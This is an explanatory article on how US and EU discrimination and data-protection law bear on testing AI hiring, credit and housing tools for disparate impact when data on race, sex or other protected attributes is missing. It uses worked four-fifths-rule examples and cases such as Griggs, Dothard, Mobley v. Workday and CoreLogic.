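# Measuring AI bias without protected-attribute data: what discrimination and data-protection law permit

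## Discrimination by effect and the missing data

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union protects people from worse treatment because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability, which lawyers call protected attributes. It covers decisions about jobs, credit and housing, among other things, and organisations increasingly use AI systems that score or rank applicants to help make those decisions. The law addresses the results of a decision as well as the reason for it, so an organisation can break the law with a rule that mentions no protected attribute if the rule excludes many more members of one group than of another and the organisation cannot justify it.

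Testing an AI system for unequal results requires comparing groups and knowing who belongs to each. Organisations often lack this information. Claimants, regulators, researchers and companies have tried substitutes, including population figures, estimates of race from names and addresses, judgements from photographs, specially permitted collections of sensitive data, aggregated official statistics, and measures of inequality in social networks that use no groups at all. These substitutes differ a good deal in accuracy and legal standing.

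### Intent and effect

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main US statute on job discrimination, covers both kinds of discrimination. Section 703(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of" that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and a claim depends on the employer's reason. If a recruiter configures a screening tool to mark down graduates of women's colleges in order to hire fewer women, a single rejected applicant could prove the case from the recruiter's emails, without any statistics.

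Disparate impact is the US term for discrimination by effect, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the company required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote a version of the test into the statute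 in 1991.

Disparate-impact law fits a hiring model more easily than the law on intentional discrimination, because an employer may buy the model from a vendor, know little about how it weighs a CV, and bear no ill will towards anyone. The EEOC's technical document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing adverse-impact requirements may apply to AI selection tools ("adverse impact" is the agency's usual term for disparate impact). The National Law Review (2026) states outright that Title VII applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for a machine-scored CV is still whether the screen measures what the job requires.

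### The US test in three steps

Under section 703(k) of Title VII, the claimant must first show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". This is the prima facie case, which the claimant must establish before the employer has to justify anything. The claimant must show a disparity between groups and trace it to a specific practice, so a workforce that looks unbalanced overall is not usually enough. If an employer uses a CV-scoring model, then an online test, then an interview, the claimant has to show which of them produces the gap. However, if the claimant can demonstrate that the elements of the process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter for a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score, though a claimant who challenges the score as a whole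 may not need it.

Next the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under the statute's definition of "demonstrate", the employer must both produce evidence and persuade the court. The statute does not define job-relatedness or business necessity, and people disagree about how much they require. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which the EEOC (2024) publishes among its regulations, call for a validation study. For a hiring model, the most natural kind would be a criterion-related study, which uses data to show that the model's scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel argued in June 2026 for a much lower bar, under which a practice need only reasonably serve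 a valid business purpose. Its opinion guides federal agencies, but courts can reject it.

If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the employer's purpose as well with less disparity. For an AI system, this might be a model trained on different data or one without an input that adds little accuracy. It cannot be a lower pass mark for the disadvantaged group, because section 703(l) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs for them, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

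### The European test

Indirect discrimination is the EU law counterpart of disparate impact. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 has the standard wording, and parallel directives use nearly the same words for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on one of these grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

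A court applying this to a hiring model would begin with the disadvantage. The claimant must establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination, the European form of the prima facie case, and the burden of proof then passes to the employer. Choosing capable staff is plainly a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show. The model is appropriate only if it actually helps to find capable staff, and necessary only if the employer could not achieve the same aim by means that disadvantage the group less.

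Both systems consider alternatives, but in the United States the claimant must put forward the better practice, while in the EU the question of alternatives is part of what the employer has to prove. The directive also refers to a practice that *would* put people at a disadvantage, which may allow a claim before anyone has counted the people affected. Its text sets no numerical threshold for the size of the disadvantage.

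### A worked example

Take a hiring model that assesses 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 80 | 120 | 200 | 0.40 |

The usual US measure divides the lower selection rate by the higher, which here gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The model falls well short of 0.8. To reach it with group B unchanged, the model would have had to select 40 people from group A.

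The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for agencies deciding what to look into, and the EEOC guidelines qualify it in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small. If the model had selected 3 of 10 from group A and 5 of 10 from group B, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance alone would often produce a gap like that. With 100 in each group, the gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.9 times its standard error (the typical size of gap that chance would produce if the two groups had the same underlying rate), so chance is a poor explanation. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A model that selected 4,500 of 10,000 from one group and 5,000 of 10,000 from the other would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.9, even though the gap is about seven times its standard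 error. Whether 500 lost places are significant in practical terms is a matter of judgement.

Under the guidelines, agencies do not usually examine the individual components of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. They could therefore miss a biased screening model when a later interview stage evens out the totals. In court, however, a balanced final result is no defence to a claim that one stage was discriminatory, as the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

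The rule may not last. It was still in effect in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the guidelines were unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review. Rescission would remove the agencies' benchmark, but claimants would still have to compare selection rates somehow, because Title VII itself requires them to show a disparity.

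Without the first column of the table, the employer knows only that the model selected 80 of 200 people. That overall rate of 0.40 is compatible with both perfect equality and the total exclusion of one group. Knowing that each group supplied exactly 100 applicants helps little. If *a* is the number selected from group A, then group B has 80 − *a* selections, and the ratio of A's rate to B's is *a* / (80 − *a*). The model satisfies the four-fifths rule if *a* is between 36 and 44 and fails it otherwise, but the employer's records are consistent with any value from 0 to 80. To calculate the ratio, the employer must have data linking group to outcome, either for each person or as a count for each group, and no amount of separate information about group and outcome can supply that link.

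### Why the labels are missing

In US consumer lending, the main reason this data is missing is that the law restricts lenders from asking for it. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2017), Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances. The rationale is that a lender that does not know an applicant's race will find it harder to act on it. Mortgages are the large exception. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.5*, says that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants for certain home loans, and it describes a similar duty for some small-business credit. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, also lists an exception for information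 that a court or an enforcement agency requires. Car loans, credit cards and ordinary personal loans mostly fall outside these exceptions, so lenders do not have this data for those applicants.

Regulation B has an exception for self-testing. Under § 1002.5(b)(1), a lender may ask about race and the other listed attributes to check its own compliance with the Act, provided that it tells people why it is asking and that they need not answer. A self-test qualifies only if it creates information that the lender could not get from its loan and application files, as when it sends testers to pose as borrowers. Reanalysing old loan decisions does not count. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B but left the rules on requesting information unchanged, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer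 Law Center, an advocacy group.

In the EU the obstacle is broader. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, by default, the processing of special-category data, which means personal data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or membership of a trade union, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collecting and storing it. The same article contains exceptions, such as explicit consent, and Article 4a of the EU's AI Act adds a narrow permission for detecting and correcting bias. Sex and age are not special-category data, so a European employer can usually test a hiring model for bias against women with data it already holds, under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. Processing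 ethnicity data to test for bias against an ethnic minority is prohibited unless an exception applies.

US employers face no comparable ban, and the Uniform Guidelines expect them to keep records of the impact of their selection procedures by sex and by race or ethnic group. Employers with large numbers of applicants may keep these records for a suitable sample. If an employer keeps no such data and has fewer members of a group in the job than the relevant labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. But the records need not cover religion, and the guidelines do not apply to age or disability, so even a diligent employer may have no data on these attributes.

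Many firms never ask applicants about protected attributes, or ask and get no answer from a large share of them. A software vendor may see only the CVs. An employer that measures a disparity can also face a legal claim if it ignores the result and another if it responds in the wrong way. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used the results. Some lawyers will conclude that it is safer not to measure disparities.

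Companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, file an EEO-1 form with the federal government each year. The form gives the number of workers by sex and by race or ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026). It doesn't include rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from the form on its own. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the EEO-1 and five related reports.

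### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on algorithmic bias use "proxy" to mean two different things, and this often leads to mistakes in arguments about whether proxies are lawful.

An input proxy is a variable inside a decision system that tracks a protected attribute. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a model that scores applicants by postcode can reproduce much of the effect of scoring them by race, so deleting the race field does not make a system fair. Some input proxies are lawful and hard to avoid. Regulation B limits what lenders may ask about marital status, but the CFPB commentary allows them to ask about alimony payments and who else is responsible for a debt, even though the answers may reveal a marriage or divorce. The rewritten commentary on disparate impact, which NCLC quotes, also uses "proxies" in this sense. Under it, neutral criteria that stand in for protected characteristics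 are still prohibited, but only if someone designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming people based on those characteristics.

A measurement proxy is information that an auditor uses to estimate group membership in order to test a system for bias. It need not play any part in the system's decisions. A lender with no race data might estimate race from surnames and addresses after the loans have gone out, then compare approval rates across the estimated groups. Errors in these estimates can hide bias. Suppose an auditor of the hiring model above assigned 30 people in each group to the wrong group, regardless of whether the model had selected them. On average, the auditor would count 36 selections from group A and 44 from group B, a ratio of 0.82, so a model that plainly fails the four-fifths rule would appear to pass it.

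A postcode may introduce discrimination into a credit model's decisions, but it may also be an auditor's only means of detecting that discrimination. A firm that holds estimates of race for an audit has to keep them away from the people and programs that make decisions, because a model that used them would be relying on a far more direct indicator of race than a postcode.

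## Where liability for effects alone still exists

A measured disparity creates legal risk only where the law imposes liability for effects, known as disparate-impact liability. In the United States, that depends on the statute. Since April 2025, the federal government has been trying to end disparate-impact liability wherever it can, which is much easier where the liability rests on an agency's own rules than where Congress or the Supreme Court established it.

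### Five federal statutes

| Statute | What it covers | Basis for disparate-impact liability |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | The text of the statute, since 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment of people aged 40 and over | Supreme Court ruling, 2005 |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and mortgages | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All kinds of credit | A few appeals-court rulings and, until July 2026, an agency regulation |
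| Title VI | Programmes that receive federal money | Agency regulations only |

Liability for effects alone is most secure under Title VII because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. Only Congress can remove it, unless the courts find the provision unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia raised that possibility in his *Ricci* concurrence, writing that the provision puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it pushes employers to judge their policies by racial results. No majority of the Supreme Court has adopted this view.

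The age discrimination act is weaker than Title VII for anyone challenging a hiring model. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), four justices read a clause about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's "status as an employee" as allowing disparate-impact claims, and Scalia supplied the fifth vote by deferring to the EEOC's interpretation. Employers have an easier defence than under Title VII, since they need only show that a reasonable factor other than age explains the result. Two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in 2016 and the Seventh in 2019, concluded from the words "as an employee" that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims.

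In the leading housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court relied largely on the act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or another protected attribute. It also held that a claim fails unless the claimant can point to a policy that caused the statistical disparity. The ruling extends to mortgage lending, so a bank that scores mortgage applicants with a model can still face a federal claim based on the model's effects.

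In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations, which it adopted in 2013 to set out how the parties must prove and answer such claims (HUD, 2026). Kelly (2026) points out in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that liability would survive because it rests on judicial precedent. Courts would have to decide claims without the department's framework. The proposal was not yet final in late April, when Lehman (2026) wrote *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

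Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to bodies that receive federal money, such as hospitals, universities and state benefit agencies. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated the statute as a ban on intentional discrimination only and held that private individuals could not sue to enforce agency regulations against disparate impact. Since then, disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI has depended on the agencies. The Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact provisions in a final rule published on 9 December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

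The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that rewrote the regulation, the CFPB counts two appeals courts that assumed it does without deciding the question and two that found such liability. The Fifth Circuit's decision finding liability was later vacated on other grounds, which leaves a 1982 ruling from the Ninth Circuit. Disparate-impact liability under the Act had depended mostly on Regulation B.

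### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing this liability under every statute, including Title VII, and must reconsider their pending cases and existing court orders. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* criticises the pressure on agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees that the agencies had already won. Trump also revoked the presidential approvals from 1966 and 1973 that supported the Justice Department's disparate-impact regulations under Title VI.

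The order's account of the law is inaccurate. Trump describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination that arises, in certain circumstances, from any difference in outcomes. Under Title VII, a difference in outcomes does not even make a prima facie case until the claimant traces it to a particular practice. The order's other complaint, that fear of liability leads organisations to adjust their decisions by race, is better supported. New Haven did much the same in *Ricci* when it threw out its exam results.

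The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact, leaving the affected workers to bring their own lawsuits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and the FDIC removed it from its examination manual in August. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the credit rule as part of this wider reduction in fair-lending supervision.

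The CFPB proposed that rule in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. It took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B used to state that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. It now states that the Act provides for no such test. The CFPB also deleted the passage that applied most directly to lending models, a warning that neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could be challenged because of their effects.

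Some lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep using "proxy analysis", meaning estimates of applicants' demographics, to check their own compliance. They wanted this confirmation because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still expose them to disparate-impact claims. The bureau refused to add anything to the rule, saying that useful guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to tell lenders how to comply with other laws. The rule therefore does not prohibit proxy analysis for this purpose, but it gives lenders no assurance about using it.

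The bureau also declined an industry request to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish intentional discrimination, and left that question to the courts. A lender that finds a large gap in its approval rates may therefore still face legal risk, because a claimant might use the finding as evidence of intent.

### The argument over the credit act

The CFPB starts from a passage in *Inclusive Communities* that requires courts to read a discrimination statute as covering disparate impact when its wording refers to "the consequences of actions" as well as the actor's state of mind, if that reading fits the statute's purpose. The employment statutes refer to consequences with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect", and the Fair Housing Act does so with "otherwise make unavailable". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on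 the basis of race, sex and other listed attributes, and the bureau finds no comparable phrase about effects in the act.

Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, poses a difficulty for this argument. Its wording is close to the credit act's. It bars lenders from discriminating in a transaction "because of" race and, like the credit act, contains no phrase about effects. Yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the section supports disparate-impact claims.

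The bureau answers that the Court must have relied on neighbouring text. The Court cited *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), about a school-funding statute that placed a general ban on discrimination directly beside a ban on practices resulting in disproportionate dismissals of minority staff. It also pointed to an exemption in section 805 for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if the section reached only intentional discrimination, since an appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race. The exemptions in the credit act do not show that Congress had disparate impact in mind, because they allow conduct that could otherwise count as intentional discrimination, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

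This reading is plausible, but the bureau itself complains that the Court barely explained its ruling on section 805(a), so the bureau has to reconstruct the Court's reasons. A court could just as easily conclude that two lending provisions with nearly the same wording should have the same meaning.

Opponents also point to the credit act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They infer that some violations must be unintentional. The bureau replies that intention comes in degrees. The opponents' argument is fairly weak for a simpler reason, because a lender can break the Act by accident without causing any disparate impact, for instance by failing to tell a rejected applicant why it refused the loan.

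The legislative history favors opponents of the new rule. In 1976 a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies would be "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations, relied on the committee reports when it adopted the effects test in January 1977. The Senate committee was describing legislation that Congress was about to pass, because Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976 when it added race and other attributes to the original ban on discrimination by sex and marital status. The re-enactment answers an objection from some supporters of the new rule, who argue that a 1976 report cannot explain a ban that dates from 1974.

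The effects test then stayed in the regulation for almost fifty years. Opponents told the bureau that other federal regulators and the Justice Department had accepted it throughout, and that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. The bureau gives this little weight, because the regulation had always relied on legislative history rather than the Act's wording and because Congress's failure to act proves little. The bureau also argues, fairly, that the credit act has never had a body of rulings comparable to the one under the Fair Housing Act. Nine appeals courts had recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended it, and the Supreme Court treated their agreement as support for that reading.

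Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two fair-lending non-profits and two consultancies filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the bureau exceeded its authority and that its acting director's appointment was invalid (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact*, 2026). The second argument would defeat the rule however the court reads the Act. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog's writers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court and think the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending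 Protections*, 2026).

### What an agency's reading binds

The new Regulation B determines how the CFPB's own examiners and lawyers treat lenders, but it does not settle what the Act means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency, and the CFPB accepts that courts have the last word on whether the Act covers disparate impact. The rule also does not cover most car dealers, because the Federal Reserve Board still has the power to write the credit regulations that apply to them.

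A rejected borrower can still sue under the credit act and argue that the statute covers effects. In the western states of the Ninth Circuit, the 1982 ruling supports that argument. However, the Act protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will surely rely on this defence for loans they refused after 21 July 2026, but it may not protect them. A lender may struggle to show that it acted "in conformity with" a rule that did not require the practice that caused the disparity. Still, the defence makes such a lawsuit riskier, even for a claimant who is right about the statute.

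The executive order has less legal force than the rule, since a president cannot amend Title VII or overrule *Inclusive Communities* by telling agencies to focus their enforcement elsewhere. But claimants still lose considerable practical help, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records for thousands of applicants before anyone files a lawsuit. Without the agency's help, a rejected applicant sees only one decision and must usually sue to obtain the rest of the data through the court.

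### State law and *Mobley v. Workday*

State discrimination laws continue to apply, and several states have extended them to automated decisions. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In his order, Trump told the US Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact laws, but the order cannot override them by itself.

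New Jersey's civil-rights agency adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. They apply to housing and credit as well as employment, and directly address automated decision tools. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, with effect from 1 January 2026, to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring and other employment decisions. The amendment separately prohibits using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected attribute.

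California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and they make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. An employer that avoids measuring disparities for fear of what it might find could therefore weaken its own position. As passed in 2024, Colorado's more ambitious AI Act required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including discrimination by effect. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 while lawmakers argued over a narrower replacement, so a company should check which version applies.

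Private claimants are also testing federal law against AI vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in California in 2023 after employers using its hiring platform rejected him more than a hundred times. In July 2024 the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed. The judge reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if the employers had delegated part of their screening to its software. Otherwise, an employer might blame the vendor for a biased score, and the vendor might respond that it had not hired anyone.

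In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over whom the platform had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The judge did not decide whether the software disadvantages older people. The appeals-court rulings against applicants under the age discrimination act do not bind a court in California, but they show that the collective claim depends heavily on a disputed reading of one clause.

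### The European contrast

Indirect discrimination remains unlawful under the EU directives, and no single official or agency could remove that prohibition as the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Repealing or narrowing the Race Equality Directive would require unanimous agreement among the member states and the European Parliament's consent. The directives take effect mainly through national laws, which claimants can enforce in national courts.

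EU law also has gaps, which vary by attribute. The race directive covers employment, education, social protection, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment and training, so it doesn't reach a credit model that disadvantages older borrowers. Some national laws go further. A European who is refused a car loan has a firmer basis for a race discrimination claim based on effects than an American does.

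## Population figures and surveys as evidence in US cases

Claimants in the United States have won disparate-impact cases without data on the people who applied. They have used published figures to show how many members of each group would fail an employer's rule, and more recently they have used a survey of a company's customers. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on whether the people counted resemble the people subject to the rule.

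### Census tables and height charts

The evidence of disparity in *Griggs* is in a footnote citing the 1960 census for North Carolina, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had completed high school (FindLaw, 2024). On those figures, Black men met the diploma requirement at about 0.35 times the white rate. For the intelligence and aptitude tests, the Court cited a separate EEOC case in which 58% of white people and 6% of Black people had passed a set of tests that included both of Duke Power's. Neither figure described applicants to the company. The census counted men across the state, including those who would never have applied. The plant had only 95 employees, 14 of them Black, so its own records could not have shown much.

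Six years later, in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a defendant objected directly to this kind of evidence. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, and it rejected Dianne Rawlinson for being too light. She had no figures on other applicants, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures for people aged 18 to 79.

| Requirement | Women excluded | Men excluded |
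|---|---|---|
| Height | 33.29% | 1.28% |
| Weight | 22.29% | 2.35% |
| Both together | 41.13% | Less than 1% |

The last figure for men cannot be right, because the weight rule alone excludes 2.35% of them. In a footnote, the Court put the true figure between 2.35% and 3.63% and called the discrepancy insignificant. Women pass at about 0.6 times the men's rate with any of these figures.

The Court gave two reasons for not requiring data on applicants. People who know they don't meet a published requirement may never apply, so a count of applicants would miss some of those it excludes. The Court also saw "no reason to suppose" that men and women in Alabama differed markedly in height and weight from people elsewhere. The state could have offered better figures if it thought these were misleading, but it offered none. Rawlinson won on the height and weight rules, although the Court upheld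 a separate regulation that kept women out of guard jobs in close contact with inmates at men's maximum-security prisons. The EEOC repeats the point about discouraged applicants in its manual on height and weight requirements.

A height limit suits this method unusually well because the rule is public and mechanical, and statisticians had already measured the trait. Anyone with the national figures could calculate what share of each group the rule would exclude. Nobody has comparable figures for a score that a model computes from hundreds of inputs, because nobody has run the model on the whole population. Claimants who challenge automated scoring have instead used figures for one input, such as criminal records or credit history, and argued that the disparity carries over to the score. The argument about discouraged applicants also helps them less, because few tenants know what score a screening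 company would give them, whereas Rawlinson could have looked up the rule and weighed herself.

### When the population is the wrong one

The main limit on population figures comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wards Cove Packing Co., Inc. v. Atonio* (1989), which held that the people in the jobs at issue should generally be compared with the *qualified* people in the relevant labour market. At two companies' salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the other jobs, which were largely skilled and nearly all better paid. An appeals court had treated that contrast as a prima facie case of disparate impact, and the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

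Line workers were a poor stand-in for people qualified to work as accountants, electricians or boat captains. They were also a poor stand-in for candidates for the unskilled jobs away from the line, because most of them had not sought those jobs and many qualified people worked elsewhere. The Court also objected that the companies recruited many line workers through a predominantly non-white union, and could have eliminated the disparity by dropping the union, without changing how they filled the better jobs. The disparity was therefore a poor measure of the practices being challenged.

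Congress overrode other parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991, including its lighter burden on employers, but courts still use the qualified population as the comparison. Where labour-market figures are difficult or impossible to find, *Wards Cove* lets claimants use other measures, such as the racial make-up of otherwise qualified applicants. The evidence in *Dothard* fits the rule fairly well because the general population was close to the qualified one. Apart from meeting the height and weight requirements, a guard needed little more than a high-school education, a driving licence, reasonable health and an age between about 20 and 45.

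Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Dothard*, was not convinced that many of the women seriously interested in prison work would fail the height and weight rules. People who choose to apply for an unusual job may also differ from the general population in other ways.

National workforce figures can suggest a large disparity that does not exist among the people who apply for a job. Suppose a shipping company uses a model that rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and that 35% of women and 12% of men in the national workforce have such a gap. The model would pass 65% of those women and 88% of those men, a ratio of 0.74, which is below the four-fifths threshold. But the job requires months at sea, and few people with young children apply. Of the 200 women who apply, 28 have a gap, as do 33 of the 300 men. The model therefore passes 86% of the female applicants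 and 89% of the male applicants, a ratio of 0.97.

However, the choice between applicant and national figures depends on why the other women did not apply. If the months at sea put them off, the applicant figures are the right ones for judging the rule about gaps. If women with gaps gave up after reading the rule in the company's advertisement, the applicant figures understate the rule's effect and the national figures are closer to the truth. The 500 applications are consistent with both explanations, so the parties need evidence about why people did not apply.

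### CoreLogic and criminal records

CrimSAFE, a product of the tenant-screening company CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, searches criminal records for landlords. Each landlord chooses which kinds of offence count and how far back to search, and the software reports whether it found a disqualifying record. In 2016 a Connecticut property manager turned down Mikhail Arroyo, a severely disabled Latino man, after CrimSAFE found a pending shoplifting charge. His mother and a fair-housing organisation sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act over the software's effects on Latino and Black applicants.

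According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2020), CoreLogic knew the race or ethnicity of about four-fifths of the applicants it matched to a criminal record, because the records often included it. It had no race data for applicants without a match. CoreLogic therefore had only half of the data needed to calculate a racial disparity.

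The claimants therefore used figures on the criminal justice system. Nationally, Black people were more than four times as likely as white people to have been in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. The disparities were wider in Connecticut, where Black people made up 10.6% of the population in 2016 and 29.88% of those arrested. The state did not record arrests by ethnicity, so there was no matching figure for Latinos, Arroyo's group.

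Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and Judge Vanessa Bryant refused both requests on the disparate-impact claims. She identified three situations in which general population figures may be used as evidence: when there is no reason to suppose that local people differ from the general population, when the actual applicants may not reflect the potential ones, and when data on actual applicants is unavailable. She wrote that defendants "cannot insulate themselves" from disparate-impact claims by failing to record applicants' race.

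CoreLogic objected that Connecticut's towns differ in racial makeup. Hartford was 38% Black and Willimantic 7%. The judge pointed out that the relevant question is whether the gap between Black and white arrest rates is larger in one place than in another, which these percentages don't show. She still left for trial whether the whole state was the market for these landlords' flats and whether statewide figures represented the people who look for subsidised flats in cities.

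She accepted general figures more readily than courts in employment cases tend to, because renting a flat depends largely on income and location, while many jobs require unusual qualifications. In *Mandala v. NTT Data*, a New York judge rejected national conviction and arrest figures in 2019 because the jobs were for web and Salesforce developers, and people qualified for those jobs may have quite different records from the general public. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020, over a dissent, but in 2023 it gave the claimants another chance with a revised complaint.

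In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut wrote that CoreLogic's unfiltered search product found a criminal record for 14% of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported one for 6% of the same pool. The landlords' settings removed more than half of the matches. Prison statistics also cannot show whether those settings removed the same proportion of matches for every group, so the disparity among the people CrimSAFE flagged could have been larger or smaller than the national disparity.

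When few applicants are flagged, the choice of measure also affects how large a disparity appears. If a product flagged 8% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants, the pass rates would be 92% and 98%, a ratio of 0.94, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Yet Black applicants would be four times as likely to be flagged to a landlord. CoreLogic argued before trial that no disparity could be substantial when its product flagged fewer than 7% of applicants. The judge declined to end the case on that ground, citing a ruling that found disparate impact from a rule affecting fewer than 1% of people.

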